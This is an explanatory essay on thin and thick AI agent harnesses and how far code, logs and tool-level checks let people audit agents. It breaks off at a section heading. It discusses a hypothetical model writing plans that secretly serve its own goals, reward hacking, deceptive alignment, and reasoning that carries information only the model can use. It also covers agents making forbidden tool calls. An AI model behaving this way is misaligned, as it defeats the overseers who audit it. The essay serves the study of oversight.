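# Thin agent harnesses and auditability

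## What an agent harness is, and what makes one thick or thin

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, determine what it returns for a given input. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) explains that the model retains nothing from one call to the next. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that developers call the harness. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's replies, and returns the results to the model.

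The word "harness" first meant armour and fighting equipment, then the tack that ties a draught horse to a cart, and it came to AI from the "test harness" of software engineering, as de Macedo recounts in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Older papers use "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for much the same thing.

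### One task, run by a loop

At the centre of most current agents is a short piece of code, the agent loop. It relies on tools, which are functions that the harness offers to the model, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. In outline:

```
context = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat at most max_steps times:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
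        return reply
    for each call in reply:
        if permitted(call): result = run(call)
        else: result = "refused"
        add result to context
return "step limit reached"
```

The context is the text the model receives at a step. Because the model has no memory, the harness sends it the accumulated history at each step.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *agent loop*, part of its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The context initially holds general instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model returns a request to run the project's tests. The code runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. The code calls the model again, and the model returns a request to read `auth.ts` and its test file. The code adds the contents of both to the context. The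 third reply contains an edit to `auth.ts` and a request to rerun the tests. The code does both, and the tests pass. The fourth reply reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The loop contains no reference to tests and no rule that an agent should read a file before editing it. With other tools, the same eleven lines could book a flight. The model's replies, not the code, determined the order of the steps, and that is all people need to mean when they write that a model "chooses" a step. The developer controls the run through the step limit and the permission check. With a limit of two turns, the run above would have stopped before the edit.

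Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, says of the model that "its reply is a request, not a decision". This is accurate about the power to act, since only the harness's code touches files or networks, and that code can refuse a request. It is less accurate about what chooses the next step, because the harness carries out any call that no rule forbids, and after a refusal the model again proposes what to try instead.

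*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop in its modern form and used the following notation. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ is the sequence (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) of everything seen and done so far. The policy is the agent's decision logic, meaning whatever determines what it does next. In the loop above, almost all of π lies in the model's weights.

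### The same task as a workflow

A developer could also write the steps down in advance:

```
report  = run("npm test")
files   = model("Which files are probably at fault?", report, file_names)
places  = model("Which lines there need changing?", report, read(files))
patches = ten replies from model("Write a fix", report, places)
for each patch in patches:
    score[patch] = number of tests that pass with the patch applied
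return the patch with the highest score
```

This is a simplified version of *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a system that repairs bugs. The full system narrows the search from files to classes and functions and then to the places to edit. It samples several candidate patches, has the model write tests that reproduce the bug, and ranks the patches by those tests and the project's existing ones. The model still does the hard part, but it only responds to prompts that the developers wrote, in the order they chose. It cannot request another file, run a command of its own or end the job. Someone who reads the seven lines above knows, before anything runs, that the tests come first, that the model will be called twelve times, and that the patch will be chosen by the number of tests passed.

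The usual names for the two designs, workflows and agents, come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide first published in December 2024. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for problems where nobody can foresee how many steps are needed. It adds that anyone using an agent must have some trust in the model's decisions.

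Much of the guide describes designs that lie between the two. In one, code runs a fixed chain of model calls with a programmed check between them. In another, a model splits the task into subtasks that the developer did not foresee, but code still requires a splitting step, a set of workers and a final synthesis. "Thick" and "thin" are therefore two ends of a scale. In a thick harness, code or fixed procedure determines many of the choices, while a thin one lets the model plan, choose the steps and decide when to stop.

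Some writers would not call the workflow a harness. De Macedo requires four things of one: a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, tools that can change something outside the model, active selection of what enters the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A pipeline that always runs the same steps fails the first condition. Taken strictly, the third would also exclude mini-SWE-agent, the best-known minimal agent, which appends every result to its history without selecting among them. A broader definition, in which the harness is all the software around the model, includes both kinds of system and allows them to be compared part by part.

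### The parts, and who decides in each

| Part | In a thick harness | In a thin harness |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Code fixes the order of steps and the end | The model chooses each step and when to stop, within a limit |
| Tools | Developers write narrow tools; code determines when each one runs | Developers supply a few general tools, often just a command line; the model combines them |
| Prompts | Developers write one for each step | Developers write general instructions; the model opens further ones as it goes |
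| Context management | Code selects what each call contains | The model selects, by what it reads and what it keeps in summaries |
| Permissions | Code, under rules that people set | Code, under rules that people set |
| Logging | Code records steps that developers named | Code records whatever the model said and asked for |

Of all the control-flow decisions, developers most readily let the model decide when to stop. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five coding harnesses. In four of them, the model alone judges whether the task is complete, though one also has a step limit. The fifth, Mingbird, which its developers tuned for small models, adds checks that the harness's own code can run.

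The tools in a thin design give the model more freedom but leave the code with less information. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that a command-line tool gives the harness only a string of text, in the same form whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. By contrast, a call to a dedicated email tool has labelled fields for the recipient and subject, which code can check before the message is sent and record afterwards. The choice of tools therefore also affects permissions and logging, which have their own rows in the table, even though code still controls both.

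Prompts and context have moved in a similar direction. Instead of one long set of instructions, a developer can supply a folder of files called "skills". The model starts with only a short description of each file and opens the full file when a task seems to call for it. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the harness's code triggers compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. The model writes this summary, so it strongly influences what information about its earlier work will be available to it later.

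Thick and thin harnesses need not differ in how they handle permissions, but some of the code that permits or blocks actions now uses a model, which complicates the comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions start interactive sessions in that mode. According to the same page, Claude Code logs each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine.

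A harness's thickness has little to do with its number of lines. The workflow above is much thicker than the loop, though it has seven lines and the loop has eleven. Barbaste and colleagues examined systems ranging from mini-SWE-agent, whose central code runs to about 100 lines, to products with a million. Claude Code is among the large ones, with 43 tools, a permission system, an interface and a plugin marketplace. In both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, however, the model chooses the next step, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found their average pass rates within two points of each other on one large set of coding tasks. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the additional code mostly handles safety, recovery from failures, cost and extensions. A product can thus have thin control flow and still contain a lot of enforcement code, which permits, blocks or limits actions whatever the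 model chooses.

### From ReAct to Claude Code

The loop predates the products that made it popular. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues gave a large language model a handful of examples in which a person had written alternating thoughts, actions and results, and the model continued the pattern. For factual questions, it could take three actions: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. The model therefore already decided when to stop, though the experimenters capped each run at five or seven steps. They did no further training for the main results. They also saw the method's characteristic failure, in which the model gets stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

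AutoGPT brought the idea to a wide public. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it on 30 March 2023 (IBM, *What is AutoGPT?*). A user gave it a goal, and it divided the goal into subtasks and prompted itself through them. The models of the time were not reliable enough for long tasks. McAteer (2026) calculates in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). This assumes that any error fails the whole task. An agent that can notice a failed test and try again would do better, but early agents were poor at this.

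Developers responded by taking decisions back from the model. Some built editors in which a person approved each change, and others built pipelines. In July 2024, a pipeline called Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. That was more than any open-source agent had managed. Xia and colleagues also preferred a pipeline because an agent may take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, which makes it very hard to understand its decisions or find the turn where it went wrong. In December 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade* still used a simplified Agentless to test its family of reasoning models on programming.

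By then the leading products had moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, with a command line, access to files, and permission rules in place of a person's approval for every change. The same year, the university team behind SWE-agent, an earlier system with elaborate tools designed for models, released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line. On the *mini-swe-agent* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, the developers explain that they heavily emphasized tools and special interfaces in 2024, and that more capable models had made much of this unnecessary. McAteer describes a general trend in which models keep absorbing the harness into their weights.

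### Two meanings of auditing

That trend matters to anyone who has to vouch for an agent, whether before or after it runs. Review before deployment uses code and documents to establish what a system can or will do. Reconstruction uses records to establish what it did and on what basis. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "auditing" for reconstruction. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email, which turns out the next day to have disclosed something it should not have. An auditor then wants to know what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what was responsible.

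Nian and colleagues observe that an auditor can inspect code and configuration before deployment, but not the behaviour that will result. After deployment, an auditor can collect the evidence that survives, but cannot recreate what nobody recorded. A system may be easy to audit at one stage and hard to audit at the other. A pipeline that keeps no logs is easy to review in advance, but its runs are hard to reconstruct. A bare loop that saves every message is hard to review in advance, but its runs are easy to reconstruct.

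One argument in AI safety is that agents built from scaffolding are easier to audit than a single large model, because people can read the code that joins the parts. A thin harness has much less of this code, and most of the logic that used to be there is now in the model's weights. The question is whether the argument still applies, and how much reviewers can learn from records and from examining the model to make up for what they can no longer read before deployment.

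## The argument that agents built from scaffolding are easier to audit

The argument dates from 2023, when AutoGPT was released. Developers who wanted more from a language model could train a better one or build more scaffolding around the one they had. Several writers on AI safety thought scaffolding was a much safer way to make progress, partly because people could follow what a scaffolded system was doing.

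### Three versions from 2023

Paul Christiano gave the shortest version of this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a post that mainly defends publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. He had helped set up ARC Evals, a team that runs such tests on AI systems. Christiano described language model agents as parts that perform tasks people can understand, joined by interfaces they can also understand. He contrasted them with systems that developers optimise end to end, where training adjusts the whole system towards good results and nobody designs the steps in between. He argued that splitting a complicated task into simpler parts makes it easier to tell what the system is doing and why, and gives people more points at which to intervene.

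Two of Christiano's other reasons concern the model inside the agent. AutoGPT takes steps that a person would approve of individually, so nobody has to define a measurable target for the whole task. That leaves less room for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the target without doing what its designers meant. Scaffolding also lets developers reach a given level of capability with weaker models, which he thought were less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other aims. Of two equally capable systems, he considered the one that relies more on scaffolding and less on model size to be safer. He did not present this as a complete argument.

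Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *On the future of language models* (2023), started from a puzzle. A model trained only to predict text is not an agent, so where does the agency of a language model agent come from? He gave three possible sources:

- **Emulation.** The model imitates a person or other agent of the kind its training text describes.
- **Selection.** Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further, and keep whatever succeeds at some task. Success often takes agency, so training tends to produce it.
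- **Construction.** Developers write the agency into the scaffolding. Code gives the model an explicit goal, asks for a plan, and turns the plan into new prompts.

Cotton-Barratt called emulation mostly a sideshow. Selection worried him because people would not by default understand the goals of an agent that training had produced. Construction seemed promising to him because it brings what he called "transparency-by-construction". The agent works out its plans in ordinary language, so people can read its thoughts. Its goals and subgoals are also text, so people can edit them. He mentioned auditing AI applications as one use for this transparency.

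The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) used the example of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built. Each resident is an agent with a written backstory and a growing file of observations. The program uses a language model to score each memory for importance, draw general conclusions from the memories, and write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running for local office and spends the day canvassing. Anyone can find out Sam's goal by reading the file. In the journal version, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the two philosophers write only that the stored sentences "play the roles" of beliefs and desires, so their argument does not require the agent to have a mind.

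Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much agents built from scaffolding would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith had estimated that if people develop artificial general intelligence, the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control is about 10%. They lowered three of his component probabilities and arrived at 0.05%, or 1.9% with smaller reductions. These reductions reflect their judgements that such agents are safer and that developers will deploy them widely.

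### The argument in four premises

Put together, and narrowed to auditing, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Most of what an agent can do beyond its model's unaided answers comes from the way developers combine model calls.
2. People can read that combination: what each part is for, and what passes between the parts.
3. What people can read is what drives the agent's behaviour. The unreadable computation inside each call does not follow a plan of its own.
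4. Developers will go on building agents this way, even when they could train a model to do the whole job.

Therefore people can audit an agent built from scaffolding more easily than an equally capable model that does the work internally.

Evidence could contradict any of the four premises, though "can read" needs a definition before anyone can test it. The premises also play different roles in the argument. If developers stop building agents this way, the comparison between the two kinds of system may still be correct, but it will apply to few systems in use.

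### Does the capability come from the combination?

In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023), Nadav Brandes treated each call to a model as an opaque atomic operation, and a chain of calls as a train of thought in plain English. He argued that such "compositional" systems would be easier to align than end-to-end models, provided that progress came more from better chaining than from more powerful operations. He thought there was a good chance of this, because only a few companies could train a leading model while anyone could experiment with chaining, and because models at the level of GPT-4 might be strong enough to build something close to human ability.

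Cotton-Barratt was also confident that scaffolding would be useful, at least in the near future. He wrote that developers would have no reason to use it only if "the trivial scaffold" did about as well as any other, which he found implausible in the short term. He thought the model alone does not limit what a scaffolded system can do, because a programmer could in principle write any hand-coded AI program as scaffolding around a model, though this would be wildly impractical.

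Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the premise in the comments on Christiano's post. He wrote that splitting a task into parts improved performance on almost no tasks, and that AutoGPT did not work. He distinguished good prompting, which clearly helped, from factored cognition, in which a process starts a subprocess that solves a subproblem and returns the answer. He knew of no fair example in which factored cognition beat good prompting.

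Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code against the game's programming interface. Its developers had tested versions without particular components and found that the components mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders built scaffolds because they could not retrain the model. He thought a company like OpenAI would probably train the model on the task and add a little scaffolding that hardly affected the result. Christiano granted that the more complex agents of 2023 added only a little to what chain of thought and simple tool use already gave, and his confidence came from extrapolating the trend.

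Brandes later wrote, in a footnote to *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), that he had perhaps been too optimistic about how much economic effort would go into better systems built on unchanged models.

Researchers can test the premise by running the same model in different scaffolds and comparing the results. If a bare loop performed about as well as an elaborate scaffold, that would be evidence against the premise, and the evidence would be stronger if the difference shrank with each new generation of models. The results could also vary by type of task, in which case the argument would hold only for some agents.

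### Can people read the combination?

The 2023 texts describe two kinds of readable material, mostly without separating them. The code that defines and connects the agent's parts exists before the agent runs, while its plans, notes and reasoning exist only once it is running. Christiano's interfaces "designed by humans" belong largely to the code. Cotton-Barratt's read access and Sam Moore's file largely involve text from the run. Reviewers can use the code before deployment, and the text from the run helps people monitor the agent at work or reconstruct afterwards what it did.

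A reader of AutoGPT's code could see that the program would ask a model to divide the user's goal into subtasks, but not which subtasks the model would propose. Christiano could still cite AutoGPT as an example of comprehensible steps, because anyone can read the subtasks as they appear. Smallville's code fixed more of the process in advance. A reviewer could learn from it that an agent would score its memories, reflect on them and then plan, though not what it would plan.

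Habryka also doubted that the parts perform tasks people can understand. Developers train chat models on human ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the resulting models pursue a messy mixture of objectives, including flattery. Christiano replied that when such models do anything clever in the real world, they do it by working on a task that a person gave them, roughly as a human demonstrator would or as a human rater would like. The two views are partly compatible, because a reviewer may know exactly what a part is for and still not know how flattery will distort its output.

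The amount of text also makes auditing difficult. Cotton-Barratt expected a vast volume of recorded thoughts and suggested automating the oversight. Brandes proposed having a second, independently trained model report worrying passages, and having people read samples to look for steps that do not follow from what came before. Under both proposals, another model does much of the auditing, and its own workings are hard to inspect.

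Readable code can also become unreadable if developers let machines design it. One reply to Cotton-Barratt held that using machine learning to find the best scaffold "should be forbidden", since it would turn explicit code into another black box. Cotton-Barratt himself saw little harm in some automated testing of scaffolds across a wide variety of tasks. But he worried about intensive testing on one fixed task, because the winning scaffold might become good at it in ways that the messages between its parts do not reveal.

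Researchers could test this premise by giving reviewers an agent's code and prompts and asking them to predict what it will do on new tasks. They could also give reviewers the messages from a finished run and ask what each part contributed. If reviewers predicted poorly but explained well, the premise would hold for reconstructing past runs but not for review before deployment.

### Does the readable part drive the behaviour?

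An agent could record a clear plan but act for other reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagined a future model, "GPT-10", that had developed its own goals. If an agent built on it had to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They gave two reasons to think this unlikely. First, the prompts don't indicate that the model's answers steer an agent, so the model has no incentive to mislead and doesn't know what effect each answer would have. Second, its weights don't change while the agent operates, so any long-term scheme would need notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

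The point about prompts applies to Smallville, where many calls contain a narrow question such as how important a memory is, but not to an agent loop, where every call describes the tools that the model's replies will trigger. The point about memory carries over better, because a model in a loop also retains nothing between calls. A scheme that spans many steps therefore has to leave some trace in the context or in files, unless the model comes up with it again each time. People could find such a trace only if they recognised it as part of a scheme.

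Cotton-Barratt argued that how far people should trust a scaffold's transparency depends on how developers trained the model. If the agent's overall goals came from selection, people should trust it less, because the system might have incentives to misrepresent its own thoughts. He therefore accepted fine-tuning that makes individual answers helpful and truthful, but opposed fine-tuning that rewards a system for getting large things done in the world. A commenter objected that the division between scaffolding and fine-tuning was too coarse, since the model's transparency hardly matters if developers fine-tune it to propose mathematical proofs and a proof checker verifies each one. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such uses differ from cases where the agency comes from fine-tuning.

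Brandes made a similar distinction in December 2024, after OpenAI had introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3. He asked separately whether a system is compositional and whether its model has undergone "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. He thought RLHF mostly makes a model more helpful with abilities it already has, while open-ended training encourages planning ahead and rewards any text that leads to a correct result, including text that looks like ordinary reasoning but carries extra information only the model can use. He considered compositional systems relatively safe as long as their models had not undergone open-ended training.

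In the longest reply to his post, a machine learning researcher defended the training he opposed. The researcher imagined a large and a small model learning modular addition. For example, "6 + 2 mod 5" is 3, the remainder when 8 is divided by 5. The developers train the large model to answer immediately, and it learns to do the sum internally, where nobody can follow it. The small model can't do the sum internally, so they reward it for written steps that end in the right answer, until it does as well as the large one. These steps probably reflect how the small model solves the problem, since it could not do so without them. The developers can check by altering a step and seeing whether the answers get worse. On this view, reinforcement learning leads a model to do in text some of the work it would otherwise do internally.

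Brandes answered that developers can get written steps without this kind of training. His correspondent doubted that such steps would ever be good enough to reduce the incentive to build larger models. Another commenter objected to the view behind the example, calling written reasoning a projection of a process that remains as opaque as before.

The example is persuasive only for problems at the limit of a model's ability. Christiano noted in 2023 that for questions of any fixed difficulty, written reasoning would become less faithful as models learned to answer them in one go. A small model that later learned to add internally could keep writing the steps without needing them. Experiments are needed to determine how faithful such reasoning is in practice. In 2023 there was already some evidence that models' written reasoning omits real influences on their answers, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini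 discounted it after failing to reproduce the result with GPT-4.

The check in the modular addition example also works for whole agents. Someone can change the stored goal, delete a line of the plan or reword the notes, and see whether the agent acts differently. If its behaviour often stayed the same after changes that should matter, or changed for reasons that appear nowhere in the text, that would be evidence against the premise.

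### Will developers keep building agents this way?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected developers to favor language agents. They argued that these agents plan better than rival designs, that people can direct them in ordinary language, that governments, companies and consumers prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits would attract investment. They also acknowledged that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, which would give companies a reason to invest in reinforcement learning. They suggested confining reinforcement learning to modules for narrow tasks within a readable architecture.

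One commenter expected developers to train models to be agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that this was a different kind of system, and that the two philosophers were claiming only that some ways of building a language agent are safer. The commenter answered that the trained kind would probably be more useful or more profitable. The claim about relative safety can hold whichever kind developers build, but the estimates of 0.05% and 1.9% also depend on developers building the safer kind.

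This was Habryka's main objection to Christiano as well. He argued that RLHF already favoured short answers and so pushed planning inside the model. He predicted that developers would next train agents in complicated, game-like environments to teach them long-term planning directly. The results would still be language model agents, but they would no longer work by the decomposition Christiano had described or be "particularly easy to audit or align". In the replies to Brandes's 2023 post, a reader similarly warned that end-to-end training might "move goals into the predictive model", improving performance but making the system less safe and harder for people to understand. Brandes answered that he had not proposed such training.

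Christiano replied that the world was moving strongly in the direction he had described, and that AI systems were learning to imitate human steps of thought and combining them into impressive results. Both men offered to bet, and the thread contains fairly specific predictions.

| Subject | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers compared with chain of thought and tool use | The gap in performance will keep growing | Chain of thought will become less faithful as models do the same work internally; no strong view on tools |
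| Splitting a task among calls that each see only part of the context | A 50% chance of an obvious gain about as large as that from chain of thought | Had found no convincing case before Voyager |
| End-to-end training | Marginal gains at most, probably smaller than those from RLHF | Probably a big difference in performance |
| What agents trained this way will look like | They will still use "superficially human-comprehensible" steps and human interfaces | The code they write for subproblems will become less readable |

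Some of these predictions could come true together. A model that writes readable steps and uses ordinary tools would satisfy Christiano's last prediction even if it made its real choices outside those steps, because he predicted only that the steps would be comprehensible on the surface. The disagreement in the row on end-to-end training is easier to test, since researchers can measure how much such training adds.

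Elsewhere in the same thread, Christiano described a plan that complicates his position. He wrote that the obvious approach was to improve performance through chain of thought and decomposition and then "distill the result back into the model", which means training the model to produce the result of the longer process directly. He preferred to do this with process-based rewards, which depend on an overseer's judgement of each action rather than on its consequences. He therefore expected some of the gains from decomposition to end up in the weights. His safeguard for that stage was the overseer's judgement during training, which a person reading the finished agent's code would not see.

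In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) makes the general case for expecting training to win. He finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later it holds progress back, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. His examples include chess, where massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A hand-written workflow is a clear case of built-in knowledge, since it records how its developers think a task should be done.

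Sutton's lesson counts most against the parts of a harness that fix the order of the work. It counts less against scaffolding that performs search, which he named along with learning as a method that keeps improving with more computation. A pipeline such as Agentless performs a simple search when it samples many candidate patches and tests them, and it can use more computation by sampling more.

Cotton-Barratt thought the lesson had "some bite". With enough optimisation, scaffolds might stop being comprehensible, and their parts might drop English for a more efficient code. He nevertheless gave several reasons why transparency might survive:

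- Readable designs can use more computation too. Language models could propose scaffolds that people can follow, and a search could be confined to those. It might even be faster than an unrestricted search, because human language contains a good deal of knowledge about which structures work. He compared evolution, which kept DNA as a fixed foundation and built quickly on top of it.
- Researchers could require transparency and accept some loss of efficiency.
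- If machines developed their own language, people could maintain tools to translate it.
- If a system's thoughts went beyond human understanding, a slightly weaker system could audit it, a weaker one could audit that, and so on down to a level people can follow.

The suggestion about a restricted search is the strongest of these because, if it is right, nobody has to give anything up for transparency. Competitors would have to agree to any rule that required such a sacrifice. One reply to Brandes put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about 0%, because people want systems that do their work for them. Translation tools and chains of auditors would depend on AI systems to report accurately on other AI systems.

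All four reasons address the danger that scaffolds will grow too complicated to read. They help less if training takes over the scaffold's job and developers delete the code, because the short loop that remains is easier to read than any workflow. Evidence that scaffolds will not become too complicated would include developers removing planning code as models improve, and companies training models on whole tasks inside the harness they will later use.

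## What reading the code can establish about a workflow and about a loop

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The shop already has four functions: `check_identity` sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, `open_account` fetches the customer's records, `ask_staff` shows a claim to an employee who approves or declines it, and `pay_refund` sends the money. Built as a workflow, the agent might look like this:

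```
1  customer = check_identity(request)
2  if customer is unknown: return "We could not confirm your identity."
3  account = open_account(customer)
4  claim   = model("Which order is this, and how much is claimed?", request, account)
5  verdict = model("Does this claim meet the policy? Yes or no.", policy, claim, account)
6  if verdict is not "yes": return "Your claim does not meet our policy."
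7  if claim.amount > 100 and not ask_staff(claim): return "Our staff declined your claim."
8  pay_refund(claim.order, claim.amount)
9  return "We have sent your refund."
```

Built as a loop, it would offer the four functions to the model as tools:

```
context = [policy, tool descriptions, request]
repeat 20 times:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call: return reply
    result = run(reply.tool_call)
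    add reply and result to context
return "A member of staff will contact you."
```

The loop has nothing like lines 2 and 7. Its rules about identity and staff approval are sentences in the policy: "Confirm the customer's identity before you open an account" and "Ask a member of staff before you refund more than $100". The model reads the policy along with the customer's request.

Researchers test customer-service agents in much the same form. The benchmark τ-bench simulates the customers of a shop and an airline, and puts the companies' rules word for word into every agent's instructions, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025). The airline policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an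 LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. If the model overlooks one of those rules, the cancellation goes through.

### Counting the paths

A reviewer could list every path through the refund workflow on one page. The workflow has three `if` lines, and each can end the run, so there are four paths: three refusals and a payment (or five paths, if payments with and without staff approval count separately). Three independent yes/no branches would give 2³ = 8 paths.

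The loop allows any of the four tools at any step. A run of 20 calls therefore has 4²⁰ possible sequences of tools, or about 1.1 trillion. Including shorter runs brings the total to about 1.5 trillion, even if we count a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund as the same call.

The number of paths is a poor measure of how hard a program is to audit, because reviewers rarely check paths one by one. A workflow with 40 independent yes/no branches has 2⁴⁰ paths, the same as 4²⁰. If that workflow pays refunds in only one place, and the line before it tests for approval, a reviewer can read that line to determine whether any path pays a refund without approval.

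Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of argument in *Agentproof*. Their program turns a workflow into a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each permitted transition. To check whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval, the program deletes the human-approval nodes and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, the program prints the route; otherwise, no path to the tool skips approval. The running time depends on the number of nodes and arrows, and the structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

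The team tried their program on 18 small workflows that they had written to include typical faults. In one, ten random test runs all missed a path on which the agent drafted an email and nobody reviewed it. A related check on the graph found that path without running the agent.

The method is less precise than a person reading the code. It assumes that an agent can take either side of every branch, so it would flag the refund workflow, in which small refunds legitimately skip `ask_staff`. A person can see from line 7 that only refunds of up to $100 do so. In the loop's graph, one model node has arrows to and from all four tools, so the search would quickly find a direct route from the model to `pay_refund`. This shows that the code permits an unapproved refund, but not that the model will ever make one.

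A program can also have very few paths and still reveal almost nothing:

```
if model("Should we pay this claim?", request) is "yes": pay_refund(request)
```

This code has two paths, and nobody could tell from reading it who will get money. A better test of auditability is which properties a reviewer can prove for every path.

| Property | Workflow | Loop, rules in the prompt | Loop, rules in the tools |
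|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no refund above $100 without human approval | Provable | Not provable | Provable |
| The agent checks identity before it opens the account | Provable | Not provable | Provable |
| The agent grants refunds fairly | Not provable | Not provable | Not provable |

### Human approval above $100

In the workflow, `pay_refund` appears once, on line 8. To reach it, a run must pass line 7, which ends the run if the amount exceeds $100 and staff have not approved. Nothing changes the claim between those two lines, so the rule holds whatever the model returns. If the model misreads a claim for $900 as one for $90, the customer receives $90 without approval, which is a mistake but doesn't break the rule. The proof holds only if `pay_refund` sends exactly the sum it receives, `ask_staff` reaches a real employee, and no other program can send refunds.

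A reviewer can prove much less from the loop's code. It shows that a run makes at most 20 tool calls and uses only these four tools, but no line checks the amount. Even if the model followed the policy in every test, those tests would be evidence about one model with one prompt, and the developer would have to repeat them after changing either.

The shop can recover the proof by moving the rule into the tool:

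```
function pay_refund(order, amount):
    total = refunded_so_far(order) + amount
    if total > 100 and not staff_approved(order, amount):
        return "refused: this refund needs staff approval"
    send_money(order, amount)
```

Now the model can call the tools in any order, and no refund above $100 goes out without approval. `staff_approved` has to look up a record that the employee's own screen created. If the model supplied the approval as an argument, the check would show only that the model had supplied it. The running total also stops the model from splitting a refund of $120 into two of $60. The workflow pays only once per run, but a customer who wrote in twice could receive two payments of $60.

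Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such checks with formal proofs. They wrote rules for the shop, airline and telephone-company agents of τ²-bench in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. The three sets of rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines. Before any tool runs, a checker decides whether to allow the call:

allow ⇔ (at least one permission applies) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no needed fact is missing or malformed)

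The team proved that the checker applies the rules correctly for every possible history of calls. One rule requires the customer to have confirmed the exact change the agent wants to make, and each confirmation works only once. In tests with five fairly small Qwen models, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. They completed 70.9% of tasks when the checker explained its refusals and 72.7% without the checker, a difference that could easily be chance.

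The guarantee holds only if the checker receives accurate facts about customers and orders, and if every call that matters passes through it. It also covers only the rules as written in Lean. An AI system drafted those rules from the benchmark's policies and people corrected them, but the proofs would not reveal a rule that was missing or mistranslated. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model translated the airline policy into 16 rules, which gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. A reviewer of such a system still has to compare the rules with the policy.

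### Identity before the account

In the workflow, `open_account` needs the customer that `check_identity` returns, so no run can open an account before calling `check_identity`. In the loop, the model can call `open_account` at the first step.

Agents do make this kind of mistake. The checker built by Sankar and colleagues stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, and 411 of them came too early, mostly because the agent had not yet confirmed who the customer was or looked up the record it wanted to use. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own account for 164 of these early calls. Larger models make such mistakes too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in which a similar checker refused calls for missing verification or consent and for wrong refund details.

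Here, too, the shop can put the rule into the tool, so that `open_account` fails until the session contains a successful identity check. Or the harness can leave `open_account` out of the list of tools until then. Either way, the reviewer can prove that the identity check comes before the account is opened.

These proofs don't show that the identity check is reliable. If `check_identity` used a model to judge whether the message sounded like the customer, line 1 would still come before line 3, but the reviewer would know very little about who could gain access.

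### Rules that a tool cannot enforce

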